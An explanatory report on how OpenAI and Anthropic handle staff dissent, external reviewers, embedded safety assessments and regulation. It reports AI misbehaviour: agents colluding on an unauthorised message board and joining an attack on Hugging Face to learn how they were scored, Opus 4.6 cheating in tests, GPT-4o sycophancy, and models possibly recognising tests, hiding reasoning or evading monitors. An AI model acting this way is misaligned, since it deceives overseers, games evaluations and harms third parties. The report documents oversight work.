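Anthropic turned to its staff about Opus 4.6 because the tests were no longer useful. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had measurements that favoured an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, but some of its testers were uneasy about it.

Among other changes, OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The automated evaluations looked good, and so did the A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, mainly in tone and style. None had specifically flagged sycophancy, which means flattering users and agreeing with them whatever the merits, and OpenAI had no launch test for it.

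OpenAI relied on favourable test results and released the update on 25 April. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. On 2 May, it published an account describing the launch as the wrong call. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, test for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests looked good.

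The testers were right this time, but that does not show how often such doubts are right. Testers may feel vaguely uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and a company that waited for every doubt to clear would release very little. OpenAI now requires whoever approves a launch to consider these doubts as a possible reason to stop, which is more modest than giving testers a veto. Previously, good test scores could outweigh the doubts. The change concerns ordinary product launches. Sycophancy is not one of the severe risks in the Preparedness Framework, so the SAG had no threshold to apply to it.

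### Taking the disagreement outside

Researchers who lose the argument inside the company can resign, as Jan Leike did, or go public. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter. They asked companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

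In reply, OpenAI defended its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The company had already said it was removing some of the more onerous language from its staff agreements, after the news site Vox reported on them the month before. Platformer also mentioned OpenAI's anonymous hotline, which OpenAI (2026) dates to April 2024. The hotline therefore already existed when the employees wrote their letter asking for a route that went further.

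Companies have since met some of these requests. Anthropic has promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly, and staff may reveal that such a clause exists. OpenAI's staff may report to an outside authority without telling the company first. But OpenAI's policy offers no route to an independent expert body, and its confidentiality agreements still bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. OpenAI justifies this by citing the importance of its technology to US national security. A researcher whose objection depends on confidential test results may therefore be able to take the evidence to a regulator but not to a newspaper.

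It is hard to tell how much of this the letter achieved. Vox's reporting came before it, and AIWI began a campaign for published whistleblowing policies in July 2025, five months before Anthropic released its own. These changes also affect how staff may object, not what a model must pass before release. On thresholds and safeguards, Anthropic's changelog credits readers who noticed unclear wording and issues that came up in discussion, but does not attribute any amendment to a staff letter or a resignation.

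## What external reviewers may see, say and decide

The external reviewers in the invented case suspect that the monitor would fail against an attacker who had studied it. Their options depend on the terms they accepted. If they see only the team's results, they can question how it chose its 1,000 attacks, but with access to the monitor they can write better ones. If they have agreed not to publish, only the company will learn the outcome. No outside reviewer at Anthropic or OpenAI can stop a release, so a reviewer's influence comes almost entirely from what they can see and say.

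### Reviewers by role

Contracted testers examine a model, usually before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed as testers the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, both government bodies, along with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. For its o3 model, OpenAI gave testers early checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) and the final launch candidates. It reported the findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so it decided how much of the testers' work appeared there.

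A reviewer of a written risk assessment starts with the company's argument, not the model, as METR did with Anthropic's Risk Reports. An embedded assessor can also look through internal material that a tester would not normally receive.

An incident investigator reconstructs what went wrong. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated. They had two days on site, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

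A compliance auditor checks whether a company followed its own rules. Anthropic has an outside review of this kind every year, but its policy does not commit it to publishing the result.

A standing advisory council would advise on a subject for years rather than review a single model or report. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's framework provides for one on severe risks. Anthropic's closest equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), but it has approval powers that an advisory council would lack. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is internal, though it can ask outsiders for opinions.

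| Role | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tester (OpenAI, 2025) | OpenAI | Versions of the model before launch | Findings that OpenAI includes in the system card |
| Reviewer of a Risk Report (Anthropic) | Anthropic, with the LTBT's approval | The report, with minimal redactions | The reviewer's own report, without confidential information |
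| Embedded assessor (OpenAI, 2026) | OpenAI | Agreed models, records and staff | The assessor's findings, subject to redaction |
| Incident investigator (Hugging Face attack) | OpenAI invited them | Internal material, with six days on site | The investigators' report |
| Compliance auditor (Anthropic) | Anthropic | Not specified | Not specified |

Neither framework obliges the company to follow any of these reviewers, and neither settles who pays them.

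### Anthropic's rules for reviewing a Risk Report

Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research. It can avoid this requirement by redacting less, which would let any outsider check the report, or by concluding that no model has crossed the threshold, even if outsiders disagree.

Since version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from April 2026, Anthropic has had to arrange an external review of all or part of a Risk Report whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) asks for one. That review may be private.

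The same version gave the trust the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic also consults the board on that choice. Candidates need experience with tests for dangerous abilities and must know how such tests can mislead, for instance when a model fakes good behaviour during training. They must also have reasons to be candid. For example, Anthropic says they should not be teams whose "revenue, reputation and success depend entirely" on continued work with it and similar companies. A group that earns most, but not all, of its income from AI developers could therefore still qualify.

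The tests for conflicts of interest are stricter. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and anyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic.

Anthropic sends the Risk Report to the reviewer within a week of submitting it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. By then Anthropic's executives have usually approved the plans, so an objection can change what the company does next but comes too late to shape the original decision. Anthropic hopes that reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the trust begin, and it may require this later. The policy does not call for publishing outsiders' comments on the draft.

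The reviewer sees almost the whole report. Anthropic may remove only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights, so it can't remove a passage just because it is sensitive. However, Anthropic may divide the report among several reviewers by expertise, and then none of them might see the whole argument. The rules also give reviewers a right to the report but not to the tests behind it. In August, Anthropic went further than its rules and gave METR unpublished data.

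The written review has to cover four things:

- whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks
- how strong its reasoning is
- whether the reviewer disagrees with any key claim, and why
- what would reduce the risks further.

It also has to judge the redactions in the public version, including whether any of them is relevant to the reviewer's disagreements. Ordinary readers need this because they cannot tell whether the missing passages would have changed their minds.

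Reviewers must not disclose confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size. They may publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review, and Anthropic does not have to reply. In the invented case, the objection to the team's attacks would appear among the areas of disagreement, and the company could keep using the monitor. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for this kind of review.

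### OpenAI's optional wording

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers outside input in three sentences, all of which describe what the company "may" do. It may ask experts to help assess a risk or decide whether safeguards are good enough. This may include testing the safeguards on a model near a new risk tier, or giving independent opinions to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI may also rely on research that it commissions or that others publish. The framework sets no test for conflicts of interest and no deadline, and it does not promise that a reviewer's disagreement will be made public.

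OpenAI's rule on external review is loosely worded, but the company used outside testers for o3, and in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) it praised independent assessments for protecting against blind spots. The rule still lets OpenAI skip an awkward review. Anthropic is less free to do so, but the difference is smaller than the wording suggests, because Anthropic must get an external review only when a report on its most capable models is heavily redacted or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) asks for one.

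### The pledges of September 2026

OpenAI's embedded assessments began with a public promise, not with its framework. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators who would have the same access as employees. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his phrase "employee-like access" and places the promise after the attack on Hugging Face.

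OpenAI had already tried something similar on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI-safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

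The two groups gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the groups could not independently disclose that it had done so. In some earlier evaluations, they had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions, and they expected more openness in later ones.

CNA reported that companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals, which gives them a reason for such caution. The worry is plausible, since METR reviews both Anthropic and OpenAI, but much of METR's value as a reviewer comes from having seen how more than one company works.

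On 22 September, OpenAI published the terms on which it wanted outside assessors to work, which set out four areas to assess and seven principles, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives the company time to fix what assessors find before they publish. The delay keeps attackers from learning about a flaw before it is fixed. It also gives the company time to prepare for an unwelcome finding, so the length of the delay matters.

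Under METR's own standard, set out in October, outside experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI named its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, such as model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needed. ITPro noted that OpenAI also linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which it had accepted independent assessment of its safety controls.

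Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. They will study whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens while staff use the models, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The team will publish two reports.

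METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. It may set its own priorities within that run, and its access includes saved versions of the model, records of what the model did and monitoring logs. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. Zvi Mowshowitz said METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. METR and OpenAI had preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

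Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks on site examining how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) among the behaviours those tests should catch. A second assessment of about eight weeks may follow in early 2027 and would include information on how the test results inform release decisions.

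The fourth assessor, Goodfire, analyses the internal workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in improving safety, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but its work still looks more like helping OpenAI's researchers than assessing the company.

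### Interviews, messages and redactions

Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with doubts about a safeguard therefore cannot raise them privately with Apollo unless OpenAI has already approved that employee. The assessors also cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

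Apollo must also follow a rule called attestation when it publishes what it hears in interviews. If an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also prevents Apollo from publishing a true account when the only evidence is an employee's statement that OpenAI won't confirm.

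OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to do so merely because the material might be unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its publications, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unwelcome.

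In return, Apollo may publicly explain the limits it worked under and how redactions affect its conclusions. These "meta-transparency" rights, as Apollo calls them, are an improvement on the summer pilot, when METR and Redwood could not independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted.

Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so Transluce's public reports could leave out the kind of model that caused the alarm.

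### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics said within days that this was not employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI-safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because staff "help you find your blind spots". Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that in many cases the company approves each member of the assessors' teams.

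Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and called the four groups good choices, but thought it fell well short of Altman's pledge. He quoted three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly over how they had shared information with outside collaborators. All three saw the terms as a retreat from the pledge. One, Mikita Balesni, had watched auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why these conversations were happening at all, given what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz argued that the dismissals, justified or not, could make other employees more reluctant to talk to assessors.

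OpenAI replied that embedded assessments do not yet have standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to interview employees who are not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models most important for checking key safety claims.

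Ahmad and the critics may both be right, because they apply different standards. Ahmad's is whether assessors can test particular claims. The critics use the standard Altman set, which the published terms do not meet. An employee can read messages, ask a colleague in another team and follow up on a remark made at lunch, but an assessor given a list of approved people and records cannot easily discover that the list is missing something.

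Narrow access weakens reassuring conclusions the most. One claim Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear case, even in a small sample, would refute this. To support the claim, Apollo needs to know that it looked wherever such cases were likely to be, but OpenAI decides much of where Apollo can look. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

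### How Anthropic's arrangements compare

Anthropic made its pledge first, but version 3.4 of its policy dates from July and has no rules for embedded assessors. The best evidence of how Anthropic treats external reviewers is METR's work on the company's August Risk Report. METR kept the right to disclose redactions in that work, but had given up that right in its summer pilot at OpenAI.

In November, METR published another assessment, on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. NPR reported that the assessment had prompted concern about how close the leading companies were to AI that improves itself. Outside reviewers can therefore do influential work without being based at the company. But a reviewer who depends on what the company sends may never learn that an important document exists. Employee-level access would help with that, but Anthropic's written rules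 don't yet provide it.

### Proposals for independent auditing

Researchers were calling for stronger outside review before either company made its pledge. At a workshop in October 2024, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". According to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), many speakers wanted standard methods, shared terms and legal protection for outside evaluators. Legal protection matters most to people who test a model without an invitation, since they have no contract with the company to protect them.

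By 2026 the debate had moved to what invited reviewers should have access to, as in METR's October standard. Anthropic's own policy goes further and recommends that third parties determine which developers must analyse their risks and argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Anthropic suggests that national regulation could achieve this in the longer run, and that auditors or standards bodies could meanwhile enforce high standards through voluntary schemes. A reviewer could then find a company's argument inadequate with some effect, which none of Anthropic's current external reviewers can do.

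Compliance review has a narrower aim, which is to check whether a company keeps its own safety commitments. Mowshowitz regards this as an evaluator's primary function. Anthropic's yearly auditor has this task, but none of OpenAI's four assessors does. Outsiders can do it fairly reliably, because they can usually establish facts such as whether the board received a report when it should have, though a company that follows every procedure can still make a bad decision.

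These schemes all need reviewers who are free to displease the company. Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules cover money and personal relationships, but a reviewer who hopes for another invitation also has a reason to be tactful. Mother Jones raised a related worry about OpenAI's programme, which OpenAI and the assessors describe as a collaboration towards "shared standards".

Reviewers can also do little with access if they lack the skill and time to use it. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, wrote that the AI agents they used for analysis often produced work that was wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Six more days on site would not have solved another problem he admitted, that the investigators lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

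Few reviewers are qualified, too. METR has worked with OpenAI as a model tester, a monitoring evaluator, an incident investigator and now an embedded assessor, and it has reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports. Apollo also tested for OpenAI in 2025. Relying on the same few groups gives them experience, but a company that fell out with METR would have few replacements. The LTBT's power to reject a reviewer matters less if there is hardly anyone else to appoint.

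## What companies did when external reviewers objected

METR has reviewed four of Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025. Each time it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but disputed part of the argument. The external reviewers in the invented case similarly dispute the evidence for the monitor but haven't shown that the monitor is unsafe. A company can answer this kind of objection by improving its evidence, without changing its decision. OpenAI has faced harder objections, including one from its own advisers, who opposed a product outright.

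### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's sabotage reports estimate the risk that a model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by undermining safety research or corrupting its successors' training data. The company wrote the first report, about Claude Opus 4, in the summer of 2025. Anthropic (2025) had determined that the model was below its threshold for automated AI research, so no decision under its policy depended on the report. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that might come later, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

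METR worked on its review from August to October 2025. It saw the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, sample data from the misalignment tests and the evidence behind the threshold judgement. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Some concerned the model's written reasoning, the text a model produces while it works through a problem. People and monitoring systems read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may stop writing them down but still act on them.

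Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary pressure of this kind, and Anthropic suggested steps toward doing so in future models.

METR graded the issues it found in Anthropic's report by severity. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's conclusion, a significant issue made one of its claims meaningfully uncertain, and a critical issue would probably change the conclusion. An early draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. METR confirmed that Anthropic's published report addressed many of the points METR had raised earlier, but some issues in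 the final list were new, so the drop of 11 may not be the number Anthropic fixed.

The main remaining disagreement was about what the model could hide. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning during complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but thought that simple reasoning might need no written steps. For instance, a model might recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave well for that reason alone, without writing this down. Anthropic's tests for misalignment would then be less reassuring than the company claimed.

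METR still considered the risk very low, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities, a reason that weakens as models become more capable. METR also had to accept many of Anthropic's answers without verifying them. It managed to interview only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's, and it acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

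### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 METR received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. It asked the company more than two dozen questions and sent it a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR then published separate reviews of the original and the revision. In both, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

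METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the original report, raised two major objections. The first was that Anthropic's tests might have missed misbehaviour. METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its own tests, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it had used different equipment and detection methods for the two models. None of the cheating was severe, but METR inferred that Anthropic's tests might have missed other problems too. It also expected the model to recognise many of the artificial scenarios as tests. The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do, and relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees.

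After Anthropic's revision, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. For example, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals, but had looked mainly at reinforcement learning. METR had replied that such goals might also come from other stages of training. After the revision, METR withdrew this objection and raised its verdict on the claim from "mostly agree" to "agree".

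METR maintained both major objections after the revision. It was still uncertain whether Opus 4.6 was unable to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It also wanted the company to restore the 2025 report's assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. If that assumption was false, Anthropic's case against sabotage inside other companies would be much weaker.

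METR had raised both major objections, in some form, the previous October. It had rated evaluation awareness a significant issue and recommended better ways to establish the limits of models that could handle tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. Anthropic had less than four months between the two reports, a short time to develop new kinds of test. METR still believed suitable tests were feasible and asked Anthropic to develop something more rigorous than a staff survey.

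METR also dropped or downgraded some objections because of information that Anthropic gave it privately. Readers of the public report have to rely on METR's judgment that this information was convincing. In one case, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes.

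### The Risk Report of February 2026

METR objected more strongly in its next review, which covered the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about automated research. That part relied on the same staff survey. METR (2026) found that the report did not "adequately" support its conclusion, but accepted the conclusion anyway, largely because of evidence from outside the report. Without that evidence, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more information and, if the answers had been inadequate, would have rated some of the issues critical.

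Besides the flaws in the survey, METR found two gaps in the argument:

- Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other sciences, on the theory that a model unable to automate AI research could not yet automate dangerous work in, say, biology. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted Anthropic to argue for it and, ideally, to compare how well AI does in the different fields.
- Anthropic argued only that the model could not fully automate research, and did not rule out a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

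METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a draft review in April. In May it published two versions of the review. The first assessed the report as it stood, and the second assumed Anthropic would make the corrections METR expected. The second omitted one significant and one minor issue, including the misstated survey result. It kept both gaps in the argument, so METR evidently did not expect Anthropic's corrections to address them.

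In its work on the August Risk Report, METR addressed the quality of the evidence and also doubted that the models were still below the early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's open-weight models

In 2025, OpenAI released the gpt-oss models with open weights, so anyone can download and modify them. OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could retrain such a model to ignore its safety training or to cause harm, and that the company could not then add safeguards or withdraw access. It therefore retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for harmful purposes, as an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning.

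METR and other outside reviewers advised OpenAI on the method. METR (2025) made several recommendations about ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had come close to the company's High threshold in biology and had beaten the experts' scores on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. METR reasoned that the quality of ProtocolQA was especially important because its result might determine whether a model counted as High.

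OpenAI reported that it had adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, and it gave METR reasons for rejecting the others. The model card, a document much like a system card, lists which recommendations OpenAI implemented and which it did not, so readers can judge the refusals. That is harder when a company simply revises its report. The numbers alone do not show how much METR influenced the tests, since one rejected recommendation could matter more than several accepted ones.

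OpenAI received this advice early enough to act on it before an irreversible release. METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 reports came out weeks or months after customers had started using the model. But the gpt-oss reviewers influenced only how OpenAI measured the risk. OpenAI itself decided whether the risk was acceptable, and it released the models.

### The plan for an adult mode in ChatGPT

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI announced a standing council of eight outside experts on mental health and the effects of technology. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising the company, asking questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. Hours later, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic content. He had not told his employees in advance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.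 Altman wrote that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world" and suggested that the feature would increase growth and revenue.

The council unanimously opposed OpenAI's plan for an adult mode in ChatGPT, the Wall Street Journal reported. The council warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly gain access to the feature. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* adds that one member cited people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, and said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI continued to work on the feature, though it planned to allow only text at launch.

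The warning about minors matched a measurable fault in OpenAI's age-checking system, which at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, it would have treated about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly underage users as adults.

In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode indefinitely. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said that it wanted to work on other products first and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed, but insisted that adult mode was still coming. The council may have strengthened the internal concerns, but OpenAI did not attribute the delay to the council, and the faulty age check would have been a reason to wait even if the council had approved the plan.

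### The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face

The three outsiders investigated the attack on Hugging Face after it had happened, and California has since sued over it. When the investigators complained about limits in the data they had first received, OpenAI gave them extra days on site to compensate, which was a small concession for the company.

METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

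OpenAI's chief scientist had instead stressed that the company underestimated the model. Both explanations can be true, but they suggest different remedies. Better forecasts of a model's abilities would help OpenAI avoid underestimating a model again. The investigators' findings suggest that OpenAI must also monitor how agents behave as a group, since a forecast for a single agent might miss what hundreds can do together.

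The investigators depended on OpenAI for their data, so their report was not a fully independent check on the company's account. One critic objected that they had used a model responsible for some of the misbehaviour to help analyse the records. That may be harmless if the model only summarises, but the analysis would be unreliable if models were hiding one another's misbehaviour. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and began rewriting its safety framework around the same time. The attack alone gave it ample reason to do both, so it is hard to tell how much the investigators influenced either decision.

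### Which objections made a difference

| Case | Main objection | What the company changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 pilot report | Opus 4 might recognise tests and hide simple reasoning | Corrected an answer about training and revised the report | Conclusion that the risk was very low, which METR shared |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Tests might miss misbehaviour, and there was little evidence of the model's limits | Revised the report, after which METR dropped eight issues | The conclusion, which METR shared, and both main weaknesses |
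| Risk Report of February 2026 | The survey and the argument were too weak to support the conclusion | METR expected a correction to the survey result | The conclusion, which METR shared |
| gpt-oss | The tests of misuse needed improving | Adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations | Eight recommendations not adopted; the release went ahead |
| Adult mode | All eight advisers opposed the feature | Postponed the launch, citing other reasons | The intention to launch it later |
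| Hugging Face attack | Too little data for the investigators | Invited them back twice | Dependence on OpenAI for data |

Most of these changes took little work. Anthropic corrected an answer and rewrote passages, and OpenAI improved some tests and allowed two more visits. METR's objections about evaluation awareness and the limits of a model's abilities were much harder to address because they required new research, and they recurred in later reviews. A company can often fix many small issues in a few weeks and leave the most important one unresolved, so the number of issues it resolves is a poor measure of how seriously it takes its reviewers.

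The adult mode is the only case in which the company delayed something its advisers opposed, and their influence on the delay is uncertain. The rules for severe risks did not cover the adult mode, so the council's objection had no formal role in a safety decision.

METR's reviews of Anthropic cannot show whether an unfavorable review would stop a release. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion every time and never rated an issue critical, so Anthropic could accept the criticism without reversing anything. A review that found the risk unacceptable before the model came out would be a better test, but neither company has published one.

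Such reviews may exist without the public knowing. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and the February Risk Report, but did not. It had also let METR reveal that the reviews were under way, so a veto would have been easy to notice. METR hopes that in future Anthropic will be able to redact its reviews but not block them. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. Where companies have these powers, harsh reviews are less likely to be published than favourable ones.

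Press reports probably skew the record the other way, toward disputes. The council's opposition to adult mode became public through a newspaper, and newspapers have little reason to report advice that a company accepted. The published cases therefore cannot show how often companies follow their reviewers, and METR accounts for most of them.

Some decisions draw no objections because no outsider reviews them. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave outside reviewers a similar version to assess for some risks, but it disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an external review of a Risk Report but had not yet done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

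## What regulators can demand, block or punish

External reviewers work on terms the company has agreed to, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has only the powers that Anthropic's own documents give it. Regulators get their powers from legislation, but in December 2026 none of the regimes in the table below required a frontier developer to get official approval before releasing a model. The authorities mostly act after release, by demanding documents and punishing breaches.

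| Regime | What developers must file | Must they justify a framework change? | Can the authority stop a release beforehand? | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Framework, a report on each covered model, and serious incidents | Yes, in a changelog; the EU's AI Office gets the update within five business days | No approval step, but the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
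| California's SB 53 | Public framework, a report with each new model, safety incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | Yes, publicly, within 30 days | No | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California, with faster incident reports | Yes, publicly, within 30 days | No | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
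| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Nothing by law; companies promise internal controls and outside audits | No | No | None | September 2026 |
| UK and US government testing institutes | Nothing by law; companies offer models for testing | No | No | None | Both announced in November 2023 |

### How much force the rules have

The EU has the widest powers. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand information, test a model itself and require the developer to reduce a risk. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. According to Fortune (2026), SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. A single $1 million fine is therefore at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. The law relies more on publicity than on fines, since critics can easily attack a company that breaks its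 own published rules.

New York came closer to a power to block releases. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers make it more like California's law, and the amended Act no longer includes that ban.

In September 2026 California added two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set out a framework for independent audits of AI systems. Auditing under a public framework could address the complaint that developers choose their own reviewers.

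The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both formerly called AI Safety Institutes, rely on developers' cooperation. Like METR, they influence decisions mainly through the evidence they produce. But governments can test some things that private reviewers can't. OpenAI acknowledges in its Frontier Governance Framework that nobody outside a classified setting can fully study how a model might help with nuclear weapons.

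A government can also act without a licensing system, as the US government did when it made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models in June. So a developer that complies with every rule in the table could still face an order to stop.

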